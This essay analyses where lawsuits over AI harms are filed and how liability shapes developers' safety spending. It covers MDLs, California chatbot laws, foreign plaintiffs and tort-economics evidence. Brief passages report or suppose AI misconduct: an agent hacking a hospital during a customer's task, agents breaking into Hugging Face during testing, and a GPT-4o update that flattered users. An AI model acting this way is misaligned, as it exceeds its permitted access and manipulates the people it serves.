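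For suits over AI-generated sexual images, the biggest uncertainty is whether the federal panel will grant Potts Law Firm's request for an MDL. The panel granted 21 of 32 petitions in 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. Dechert found the panel hesitant when a petition didn't sufficiently limit the possible defendants and claims, so a request covering AI in general would have worse odds. Later plaintiffs may also find it harder to sue xAI in California if SpaceX, which is based in Texas, now runs xAI from there.

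Driverless cars are likely to produce clusters of suits only when many owners share a complaint about the software. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami awarded about $243 million against Tesla over a fatal Florida crash involving its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, so plaintiffs don't need the company's home court to win a large sum. Claims about a defect in every car are more likely to gather in one court. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent 466 sudden-acceleration suits against Toyota to one federal judge in Southern California. Those suits included both injury claims and owners' complaints that their cars had lost value.

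#### Agents that choose their own targets

Suppose a developer's agent, working on a task for a customer in New York, breaks into a hospital's computers in Ohio. The hospital would prefer to sue in Ohio, but nobody at the company chose the target, so an Ohio court may not have specific jurisdiction over the developer. The hospital can argue that the developer sells its agents to many Ohioans, but its claim may be unrelated to those sales. It can avoid this dispute by suing in the developer's home state.

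Hacking victims can sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and can do so in federal court wherever the parties live. But the Act requires intentional access, and a developer could argue that it never intended the intrusion, which would leave the hospital with a state-law negligence claim. If the break-in exposed patients' records, the patients would probably bring a class action large enough for the developer to remove to federal court.

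In a letter citing state consumer protection and privacy laws, a group of attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of one breach and to stop the tests that led to it until it could show that it could run them safely (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). If the states sue under those laws, they will probably do so in their own courts, even while private victims' suits gather in California.

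#### A single disaster

The federal Multiparty, Multiforum Trial Jurisdiction Act of 2002 covers accidents that kill at least 75 people at one location. It requires only one plaintiff and one defendant from different states, rather than complete diversity, provided the event also has a link to more than one state, such as a defendant who resides outside the state where the accident happened.

The act also lets a company remove a suit from the courts of its own state, so the home-state defendant rule that keeps the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco would not block removal. The federal judge decides who is liable and then normally sends the case back to state court to decide damages. A federal court in Rhode Island used the act to hear suits over a 2003 nightclub fire that killed 100 people.

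The act has gaps that matter for AI. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals in six cities might kill 75 people without killing that many in any one place. A terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help might not count as an "accident", which the act defines only as "a sudden accident" or a natural event that leads to one. A federal judge must also decline the case if most plaintiffs and the main defendants are citizens of the same state and that state's law governs. A disaster in San Francisco caused by a San Francisco developer could therefore stay in state court.

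Even without the act, the federal Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation gathers disaster suits quickly. It sent suits over a plane crash in Toronto to Minnesota, where the airline's operator has its headquarters, and suits over the 2024 crash at Muan in South Korea to western Washington, where Boeing built the plane. Each order came 78 days after the panel opened the matter, according to its records. If suits over an AI disaster reached several federal districts, the panel would probably also centralize them near a company whose conduct was at issue.

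### State laws that could attract cases

California passed two laws in 2025 that help plaintiffs, both effective January 1, 2026. Senate Bill 243 covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and must remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees.

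The law will probably attract fewer out-of-state plaintiffs than it might seem. It applies to companies that offer a companion chatbot to users in California, and courts presume that California statutes don't govern events elsewhere. An Ohio family suing OpenAI would have to argue that the violation took place in San Francisco, where the company designed ChatGPT. OpenAI could also dispute whether ChatGPT, a general assistant, is a companion chatbot. The law also came too late to cover the 2025 deaths that began the ChatGPT litigation.

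The second law, Assembly Bill 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Developers can still dispute causation, say the harm was unforeseeable, or blame the user. The law should matter most in suits over agents, where a developer's obvious defense is that nobody told the agent to do what it did. But courts elsewhere might reject that defense too, because a company doesn't normally escape liability by blaming its own product.

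New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that let individuals sue. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, so if they attract suits to those states, the first would be over harm from that year.

Damage caps are probably a stronger draw, though not for everyone. Ohio generally limits pain-and-suffering damages to between $250,000 and $350,000 per plaintiff, depending on the person's financial losses, with an exception for the gravest physical injuries. Its constitution forbids any limit when someone dies. If the judge applied California law, a user who recovered after months of delusions would therefore gain far more from it than the parents of a user who died.

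Filing deadlines matter less to the choice of state than they appear to. Tennessee gives an injured person one year to sue, and California gives two. But a Tennessee family that found the chat logs too late to sue at home could not save its claim by filing in San Francisco. California's "borrowing" statute bars a claim that arose in another state once it has expired there, unless the plaintiff has been a California citizen since the claim arose.

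California's causation test may help families of users who were already ill. Ayanian notes that a plaintiff there must show that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so a chatbot need not have been the only cause. The advantage is modest, since California courts usually also require that the harm would not have happened without that conduct.

### Firms, funders and first verdicts

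A few law firms made most of the filing decisions behind these forecasts. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) cites NPR's count of more than 30 suits filed against AI companies before September 2, 2026, over harm involving chatbot users. That day, the Tumbler Ridge lawyers filed about 30 more, roughly doubling the national total. In state court, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed most of the ChatGPT suits.

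The existing clusters are therefore evidence of how two or three legal teams choose where to sue, and much weaker evidence of where hundreds of independent lawyers would file. If one of those teams decided that Oregon was a better place to sue, the pattern could change within months.

Specialist firms also want to file first. Edelson (2026), a marketing page, advertises the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide and the first over AI-assisted stalking. Early filings help the firm attract clients, because grieving families who search for a lawyer find the firm with the longest list of such cases. The firm tends to file where it already has cases.

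Once cases gather in one court, suing there becomes cheaper. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman, who manages the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). New plaintiffs there can share documents and experts, while a family that sues alone in Ohio has to pay for its own. In the model, each new case lowers the cost of suing in San Francisco. But a firm that joins late has little say in strategy and may have to give up part of its fee.

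Litigation funders can speed up this process. These investors pay lawyers' expenses in return for a share of any recovery, and they usually lose their money if the case fails. They like large groups of similar claims because one set of experts can serve all of them. They also expect high returns, which makes them impatient. At a discount rate of 20 percent, filing in the quicker court in the invented example is worth $642,000, compared with $270,000 in the slower one.

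Northern California's federal court requires plaintiffs in proposed class actions to disclose their funders, but most funding agreements stay confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether funders are financing any of the chatbot suits.

Early verdicts help everyone estimate the expected award. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 used New Mexico's win against Meta as a template. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that Meta's later settlement with most of the states may have made attorneys general more eager to bring cases. Newsroom America reports that another 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI. If a large group of them sued together, they might choose one federal court, as many did against Meta, which would weaken the forecast that states will sue in their home courts.

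The first verdict in the ChatGPT proceeding could have a similar effect on families. A large award would lead lawyers to take cases they now consider too expensive, and a loss for the Raines might send the next families to another state. Lawyers could easily overreact to a single verdict either way.

The litigation over opioid painkillers grew in much the same way. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Suicide Cases Echo Opioid Litigation Path* (2026), Hayden Miller of the law firm Brown Rudnick warns that suits over chatbot suicides could become similar mass litigation. Early opioid suits by individual users mostly failed, often because judges blamed the users. Cities, counties and states then sued over the public cost of addiction. In 2017 the federal panel sent the local governments' suits to a judge in Cleveland, where they eventually numbered more than 3,000, while most states sued in their own courts.

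Results in the opioid trials were mixed. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, but the state's supreme court overturned the order, and a California judge ruled for the drug makers. The companies still agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion. A cluster of suits can evidently grow because of the size of the risk to defendants, even if plaintiffs don't win consistently. States have also moved faster with AI than they did with opioids. Florida sued OpenAI about ten months after the Raines did.

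### Claimants from other countries

Maya Gebala was 12 when the Tumbler Ridge shooter hit her three times, leaving her with a brain injury and paralysis on one side. Her family sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026, soon withdrew the suit, and filed in federal court in San Francisco in April, according to *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026). The family's lawyer, John Rice, told Mach that damages at home are "massively dwarfed by the opportunity for damages available in California".

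| Type of damages | British Columbia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and suffering | At most about C$475,000, even for catastrophic injury | No general limit |
| Death of a child | Mostly financial losses, so very little | Also the loss of the child's love and companionship |
| Punishment of the defendant | Largest award in Canadian history: C$1.5 million | Far larger awards, though the U.S. Constitution limits them |

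Rice has a stake in the comparison, and it overstates the difference for someone like Gebala because Canadian courts don't cap the cost of future care, which for a paralyzed child could run to millions of dollars. For parents whose child died, the difference is about as large as Rice says.

The model predicts that such families will sue in the United States if they have a reasonable chance of staying there. Their choice also depends on which law the American judge would apply to damages. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), California's supreme court refused to apply a Mexican limit on damages to the death of a Mexican man in a California car crash, reasoning that Mexico had no interest in protecting California defendants from paying more. The Tumbler Ridge families can make the same argument about a San Francisco company. But the man in *Hurtado* died in California, and the court's later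 decision in the *McCann* asbestos case gave more weight to the place of injury.

OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge shooting suits heard in British Columbia. It argues that the victims, police, school officials and mental health providers are there, where a California court cannot compel them to testify, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). In one motion, the company argues that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state", according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The individual plaintiffs replied in November that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account was in California.

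British Columbia's government has weakened OpenAI's argument that the province's interests require a British Columbia court. The province could have sued at home, but in September 2026 it sued in federal court in San Francisco. Attorney General Niki Sharma explained the choice by saying that the decision not to report the shooter was made in the United States, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

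Some foreign claimants prefer to sue at home. Canadian news organizations sued OpenAI in Ontario for training ChatGPT on their articles. In November 2026, Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected OpenAI's argument that the case belonged in an American court, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). Canada's exceptions to copyright are narrower than American fair use, so the publishers had good reason to avoid the United States. OpenAI asked for an American court in this dispute and a Canadian court in the other, each time the one likely to cost it less.

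Suing at home has its own risk. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) noted that the first Ontario ruling did not decide whether Canada's Copyright Act covers the alleged copying. Eleven days after the publishers won their appeal, Canada's Federal Court threw out four authors' proposed class action against Meta because the copying and training had taken place in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). Injured people wouldn't face that obstacle, because their harm happened at home.

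Europeans may soon have more reason to sue where they live. A revised European Union directive on defective products applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and covers medically recognized psychological harm, two points that families in California still have to argue. European awards will probably remain much smaller than American ones. If few Europeans sue in San Francisco over the next few years, possible explanations include easier proof at home and the cost of finding an American lawyer.

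## Do conflicting rulings make developers more careful or less?

Economists who study injury law care about how the prospect of paying damages deters harm. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will buy every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents and skip the rest, which is also the best result for society. Deterrence works this way only if expected payments match the harm, and the choice of court changes those payments.

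### A safeguard and two kinds of court

Suppose a developer can spend $60 million on a safeguard that would prevent 50 injuries costing $2 million each, or $100 million of harm in total. The developer should buy it. Half of the courts award full damages in 80 percent of cases, and the other half do so in 20 percent.

| Where the 50 people would sue | Damages the safeguard saves | Does the developer buy it? |
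|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all courts | $50 million | No |
| All in the friendlier courts | $80 million | Yes |
| All in the friendlier courts, which also award 1.5 times the harm | $120 million | Yes |
| All in the less friendly courts | $20 million | No |

Disagreement between the courts does not by itself change the developer's decision here. If every court awarded damages half the time, the safeguard would still save $50 million and the developer would still refuse it. The decision depends on which courts hear the cases. Forum shopping raises average damages when plaintiffs succeed at it and lowers them when developers do, and the safeguard breaks even once two-thirds of plaintiffs reach the courts friendlier to them.

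Forum shopping can also lead developers to overspend on safeguards. If the friendlier courts award 1.5 times the harm, the developer would pay up to $120 million for the safeguard. It would therefore buy one that cost $110 million, which is $10 million more than the harm it prevents. This assumes every injured person sues. If half of them never did, perhaps because they didn't connect the injury to the chatbot, the safeguard would save the developer only $60 million in the same courts.

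As in the earlier example of 10,000 claims, sending all the cases to one MDL judge widens the range of results without changing the average. The safeguard would save the developer either $80 million or $20 million, depending on the judge's ruling. A company that could survive either result would ignore the difference, but one that feared a ruinous loss might buy the safeguard.

### When nobody knows how much care is enough

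In that example, taking more care doesn't change the developer's chance of losing a case. Under negligence law, more care lowers that chance, so the developer also has to guess how much care a court will demand. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) works out how that guess affects a company that cares only about its average profit.

They let *x* stand for the risk the company takes, *L(x)* for the harm that results, and *F(x)* for the chance that a court would call that much risk negligent. At the level of risk that is best for society, *x\**, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is:

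[1 − *F(x\*)*] × *L′(x\*)* − *F′(x\*)* × *L(x\*)*

*L′* and *F′* are the rates at which the harm and the chance of losing rise as the company takes more risk. The term before the minus sign is the extra harm the company expects not to pay for, because some courts will rule in its favor. The term after it is the cost of being slightly more likely to have to pay for all the harm. The company takes too much risk if the total is positive and too little if it is negative.

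The uncertainty may come from one vague standard or from courts that disagree, since a developer designing a product doesn't know which court will judge it. In the next example, dollar amounts are in millions, and the percentages are the developer's chance of being liable for all the harm.

| Spending on testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if courts clearly require 20 | Developer's cost if courts disagree somewhat | Developer's cost if courts disagree widely |
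|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 60 (100%) | 55 (90%) | 37.5 (55%) |
| 20 | 38 | **58** | **20** (0%) | 39 (50%) | 39 (50%) |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 (0%) | **33** (10%) | 43.5 (45%) |

Suppose the best amount for a developer to spend on testing, from society's point of view, is $20 million. Under a clear legal standard, the developer spends exactly that. If courts disagree somewhat, it spends $30 million, because the extra testing cuts its chance of losing in court from 50 to 10 percent. If they disagree widely, the same extra testing cuts that chance by only five percentage points, and the developer spends $10 million. Moderate uncertainty can therefore lead developers to take too much care, while wide uncertainty can lead them to take too little.

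AI developers probably face both narrow and wide disagreement among courts. Nearly any judge would expect a chatbot to direct a suicidal child to a crisis line, and courts might differ only over how quickly. Developers have reason to do more there than the average court would require. Judges have not agreed on how to test an agent before it gets internet access, or on when a company must tell the police about a user. On these questions, a developer may doubt that spending more on precautions would change its chances in court much.

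If a company at fault pays only half the time, the textbook remedy is to double the damages. Calfee and Craswell showed that this is usually too much when more care also lowers the chance of losing. In the table, doubling damages under wide disagreement would move the developer from $10 million to $30 million, past the best level. Multiplying damages by 1.5 would move it to $20 million.

The pressure toward excess care also depends on how courts treat causation. Developers have reason to leave a margin when falling just short of the standard makes them pay for all the harm. If a court instead makes them pay only for the harm that the missing care would have prevented, a small shortfall costs them almost nothing, so they have no reason to leave a margin and uncertainty only reduces care. A family in a chatbot case normally has to show that the company's particular failure caused the death,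 so judges who enforce that rule strictly come closer to limiting liability in this way.

Not every scholar accepts that legal uncertainty can make companies either more or less careful. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a later article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that companies tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain. On that view, a conflict between courts mostly does harm, even to developers that want to comply.

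### Why one strict court might set the national standard

Training a separate model for every state would be very expensive, so a developer that sells nationwide has reason to build a single model that satisfies the strictest court. People in other states would then get the stricter protections too.

This works poorly when all the strict court does is award damages to local people. New Mexico has about 0.6 percent of the country's population. If its courts always awarded full damages and no other court ever did, the $60 million safeguard in the example would save the developer about $600,000. By contrast, San Francisco's courts can hear claims against OpenAI from people injured anywhere, so they can influence its design choices far more than California's share of its users would suggest.

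Some evidence comes from prescription drugs. Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2020), in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, found that when a single state's law shifts liability from doctors to drug companies, use of the drugs in that state rises. The companies sell nationally and see little reason to change their output for one state, while the local doctors face less liability and prescribe more. Similarly, if one state moved liability from hospitals to the developer of their diagnostic model, the hospitals might use the model more freely while the developer left it unchanged.

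An order to change a product is stronger than a damages award because a company cannot treat it as a cost of doing business. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. OpenAI could apply a ban on minors in Florida alone, but a limit on how it develops models would change the product for users everywhere.

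### What weakens the effect

A company can often limit a change to one state if the change is a setting in the app. Meta already faces different rules for teenagers in New Mexico and in the states that settled. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the national deal doesn't go as far as what the state had already won (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Meta can follow both sets of rules by checking where a user is. Behavior that comes from training, such as a habit of flattering users, is much harder to vary by state.

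An AI developer could respond by blocking a state or a type of user, as the owner of Pornhub has done in Texas and many other states instead of checking visitors' ages as those states require. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on where the users go. A teenager who loses access to a supervised chatbot may switch to an openly downloadable model, which nobody can change or recall remotely.

**Insolvency.** Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the danger. Possible bankruptcy has the same effect on a struggling company that faces only ordinary injury suits.

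If insurers charged careful developers less, even a company too small to pay a large judgment would save money each year by being careful. Insurers don't always do this. In the period that Currie and MacLeod studied, obstetricians' premiums depended on specialty and area, so a doctor could do little to lower them by being careful. In late 2025 several insurers, including W.R. Berkley, asked American regulators to approve policies that exclude AI claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the industry, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An exclusion gives a rich developer more to lose from a judgment, but a poor developer loses the incentive that a lower premium would have provided, and its victims may lose their only source of payment.

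Plaintiffs in the first eight suits in the ChatGPT proceeding blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month a judge coordinated the cases. A disabled man's suit over his suicide attempt also concerns that model, as Carroll (2026) reported in July in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*. A verdict against OpenAI in 2028 would still cost the company money, but it would give developers little guidance on how to build the agents on sale by then.

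Delay also reduces the developer's expected cost. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) put the average time between a medical injury and the settlement of the claim at six years. Discounted at 10 percent a year, $80 million due in six years is worth about $45 million today. The $60 million safeguard would then no longer be worth buying, even if every plaintiff reached the friendlier courts, unless the courts added enough interest to make up for the delay.

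A developer can satisfy every court by following the strictest order only if the orders don't conflict. The states suing OpenAI complain that it collects children's data without proper consent and also that it does too little to find out which users are children, as Bernard and Hendrix describe. Checking ages usually means collecting more information. One judge could require a face scan or an identity document while another forbade keeping either. The federal judge in the copyright litigation made OpenAI preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and a state judge concerned with privacy might order it to delete them.

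### What liability did in medicine and manufacturing

No published study measures whether differences between courts change AI developers' spending on safety. The closest evidence, from changes in liability for doctors and manufacturers, is mixed.

Currie and MacLeod used a 10 percent sample of American birth records from 1989 to 2001, in states whose liability laws changed during those years. They compared births in the same county before and after each change, allowing each state its own trend. Most of the laws covered injuries of every kind, and state courts later struck some of them down, so problems in maternity wards probably didn't cause the changes.

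Caps on pain-and-suffering damages raised the rate of cesarean sections by about 5 percent and preventable complications of labor by 6 percent. Laws that tied each defendant's payment more closely to its fault cut cesareans by 7 percent and preventable complications by 13 percent. Under the old rule of joint and several liability, a patient could collect the whole award from any one defendant, however small its share of the blame.

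Complications that no doctor could have prevented, such as a baby in the breech position, didn't change, which makes it more likely that the laws affected how careful doctors were. The fall in cesareans also complicates the usual account of defensive medicine, in which doctors operate because they fear being sued. Doctors earned roughly twice as much from a cesarean as from a normal delivery, so those who feared lawsuits less may have felt freer to choose the operation that paid more. For a chatbot company, the equivalent of the cesarean would be a feature that keeps people talking. But newborns' health scores didn't change, so even in this study the benefit went to mothers.

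In *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012) found that bad birth outcomes were unrelated to either insurance premiums or liability reforms. They suspected that liability was causing more precaution than was worthwhile. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 findings in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* They counted 10 results in which reforms reduced intensive obstetric procedures, 10 in which reforms increased them and 30 that showed no clear effect. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals generally gain from limits on liability.

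The review does support Currie and MacLeod on joint liability. Of nine results on joint liability and the quality of obstetric care, six showed improvement and none showed harm. The review also cites *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, in which Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal safety incidents in hospitals after states capped damages, but no detectable rise in deaths. As Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge, a study can also find no effect because its data are too noisy to show one.

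#### Research and new products

Liability could also affect how much companies invent. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent for the average firm. The effect on new products was positive at low and moderate liability costs but negative at very high ones. They compared different firms at one time, so part of the pattern may exist because companies that make complicated products do more research and also get sued more.

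The collapse of Vitek is better evidence of cause. Vitek was the leading maker of jaw implants, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after the implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had only sold Vitek the polymer. Other large suppliers feared similar suits and stopped selling to implant makers of all kinds, since these customers were a tiny part of their business.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, counted medical device patents from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, the products at the center of the lawsuits. Patents on other implants fell 36 percent relative to patents on non-implant devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Polymer innovation didn't suffer, even at DuPont.

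In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They didn't subtract the harm that some of those devices might have done.

They named AI as a natural setting for the same problem. A few companies sell access to large models that thousands of small firms build into products for therapy, schooling or medical advice. If a therapy app went bankrupt and its model supplier had to pay every injured user, the supplier might forbid all therapy apps, including the careful ones. The comparison is imperfect, since DuPont had no say in the design of a jaw implant, while a model's training largely determines how a therapy app talks to its users.

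Lawsuits against the makers themselves seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, using the federal panel's list of MDLs. During an MDL, which usually lasted about seven years, a defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new product of the same type. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, the firms' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and after the suits were safer than the earlier ones. Seven years is short relative to the life of a heart valve but would span several generations of AI models.

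Drug companies are the closest match in size to the large AI developers, but the evidence on them is the least conclusive. Critics say liability keeps useful drugs off the market, while defenders say it exposes hidden dangers. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* found no evidence that either effect is widespread enough to settle the debate.

### What AI developers changed after lawsuits

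Several developers added protections for teenagers within weeks of a lawsuit. In most cases something else was also happening.

| Change | When | Lawsuits near that time | Other pressure near that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds suicide-prevention messages and stricter content rules for minors | October 2024 | Garcia sued the same day | Press coverage of Sewell Setzer's death |
| OpenAI lets parents link to a teenager's ChatGPT account, set quiet hours and receive alerts about acute distress | September 2025 | The Raines had sued in August | A Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing, both that month |
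| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 | November 2025 | More families had sued in September | California's new chatbot law, and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| xAI restricts Grok's editing of images of real people | January 2026 | The first suits came that month | Investigations in several countries, and temporary blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia |
| OpenAI starts estimating users' ages to find minors | January 2026 | Seven suits in November | California's chatbot law took effect |

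The lawsuits probably influenced developers. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued, but such a system takes longer than a day to design, so the company had either already started work or made the promise before it had a plan. Garcia and Matthew Raine also testified at the September Senate hearing, where they put pressure on lawmakers as well as on the companies. Their suits may have influenced developers mainly through publicity and new laws, in which case the choice of court would have made little difference.

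Developers also made safety changes when no one had sued. In April 2025, four months before the Raines' suit, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users too much. Developers have also loosened protections while lawsuits were pending. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that caution about mental health had made ChatGPT too restrictive and that OpenAI would relax the limits for adults.

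The money at stake was modest for OpenAI, which has raised tens of billions of dollars. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 suits were pending against the company in June. If 20 of them ended like the $6 million social media verdict in Los Angeles, the total would be $120 million. Fear of many more suits, of losing customers or of new laws would better explain a quick response.

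The companies' internal documents could help separate these causes. If OpenAI's records included an early 2025 schedule for releasing parental controls, the Raines' suit could at most have changed the release date. Comparing developers would also help. A developer that had never been sued but made the same changes in the same month was probably reacting to something else.

The link between litigation and developer behavior is clearer in Meta's social media settlement, because the company signed an enforceable agreement to change its apps. But competition limits what a suit against one company can do. Meta (2026) said the protections "will only be truly effective if we work with our peers", meaning TikTok and YouTube, and some of its payments depend on those rivals accepting similar terms. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, sees this as an attempt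 to constrain those rivals. The payments come to less than 1 percent of Meta's yearly revenue, so the product limits will probably affect its behavior more.

#### When a safety fix becomes evidence

A developer's lawyers may advise against a quick fix, because a jury could take a new safeguard as an admission that the old product was defective. Galasso and Luo suggest this as one reason device makers delay new products during litigation.

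Courts differ on whether plaintiffs can use a developer's later safety improvements as evidence against it. Federal courts generally don't allow this to prove negligence or a defect. California bars it for negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that the ban doesn't apply to strict liability. The families suing over GPT-4o in San Francisco's state court might therefore be able to show a jury the parental controls that OpenAI added afterwards. The California justices thought admitting such evidence would do little harm to safety, because a company that sells to huge numbers of people would be foolish to risk many new injuries just to keep evidence out of one trial. OpenAI's speed in adding the controls is consistent with that reasoning, though its lawyers may also have expected a judge to exclude the evidence.

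### Can courts put a price on a catastrophe?

Today's lawsuits involve the kinds of injuries that courts handle every day, but some legal scholars want liability to cover much larger dangers, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon. Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded in a 2024 RAND report that ordinary negligence law already exposes developers to substantial liability for such harm if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices. They also warned that the law differs between states and that nobody knows how judges will apply it.

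The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) thinks existing law falls well short because the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a developer from causing a catastrophe that it couldn't pay for and might not survive. He proposes making developers pay for the danger earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where a system's failure could have been catastrophic. He would also apply strict liability to harm from the most dangerous systems and require insurance.

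Suppose releasing a model with a particular flaw carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million. If there is a 10 percent chance that the flaw first causes a smaller accident that ends up in court, punitive damages of $100 million for that accident would make the developer pay $10 million on average, equal to the expected harm. A careful developer could avoid these damages by fixing the flaw.

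The 1 in 100,000 estimate is hard to settle because courts have no record of past disasters to base it on. If a jury believed an expert who put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $10 billion. At 1 in 10 million, it would be $1 million. Judges in different states could hear the same experts and choose figures thousands of times apart, a wider gap between venues than ordinary injury cases ever produce. In the Meta trial, the two sides proposed penalties that differed by a factor of 350,000, even though the harm had already happened.

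The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use them to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the case, though it may consider the risk to others when deciding how badly the company behaved. An award based mostly on a disaster that never occurred would test that limit and probably wouldn't survive without legislation.

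Others doubt that insurers would fill the gap. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point to cyber insurance, which many expected to improve companies' security. Insurers struggled to measure which precautions worked and had little reliable data on rare, very large losses, and both problems would be worse for advanced AI.

Older work on liability and regulation gives some support to each side. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules set in advance work better than liability when a company can't pay for the harm it might do or when victims are unlikely to sue. But he also thought liability works better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and AI developers usually know far more about their models than any government does.

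A court in Des Moines may be the first to face a version of the problem, in Iowa's claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states' complaints cite OpenAI's own account of agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A county judge may have to decide how dangerous that testing was, though it has caused no known physical injuries.

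## Could one national rule or a special compensation scheme replace the patchwork?

Congress could replace state injury law for AI with one national rule, and several members have drafted bills that would do so in part. A national rule would remove differences in substantive law, but judges would still disagree about experts, and juries about damages. A scheme that takes claims out of the ordinary courts, like the U.S. program for vaccine injuries, would remove most of those differences too, but it is a poor fit for chatbot cases.

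### Floors, ceilings and bars on suits

A federal floor sets minimum protections for victims in every state, and states may add to them. A ceiling sets a standard that states can't exceed. A bar on suits stops people from suing over certain conduct.

Federal law sets something close to a ceiling for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to attack a device that passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review, unless the maker departed from federal requirements. A 2005 federal law bars most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. A similar law for AI would probably have stopped the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge suits.

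The previous section's example of a $60 million safeguard that prevents $100 million of harm shows how much the choice matters for safety. Suppose Congress sets a standard under which victims would recover half the time, instead of 20 or 80 percent of the time depending on the court.

| Federal rule | Chance of recovery in the two kinds of court | Damages saved if people sue evenly | Damages saved if all reach the friendlier courts |
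|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% and 80% | $50 million | $80 million |
| Floor | 50% and 80% | $65 million | $80 million |
| Ceiling | 20% and 50% | $35 million | $50 million |
| Floor and ceiling together | 50% everywhere | $50 million | $50 million |
| Bar on suits | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The developer buys the safeguard only when it saves more than $60 million. It saves that much under the floor, even if nobody shops for a court, but never under the fully uniform rule, because a 50 percent chance of paying is too low. Congress could fix this by setting the uniform rule higher, but the argument would then be about the level of liability rather than uniformity.

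### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The fullest federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley. It treats AI systems as products and gives people harmed by one a federal claim against its developer. A claimant can win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care.

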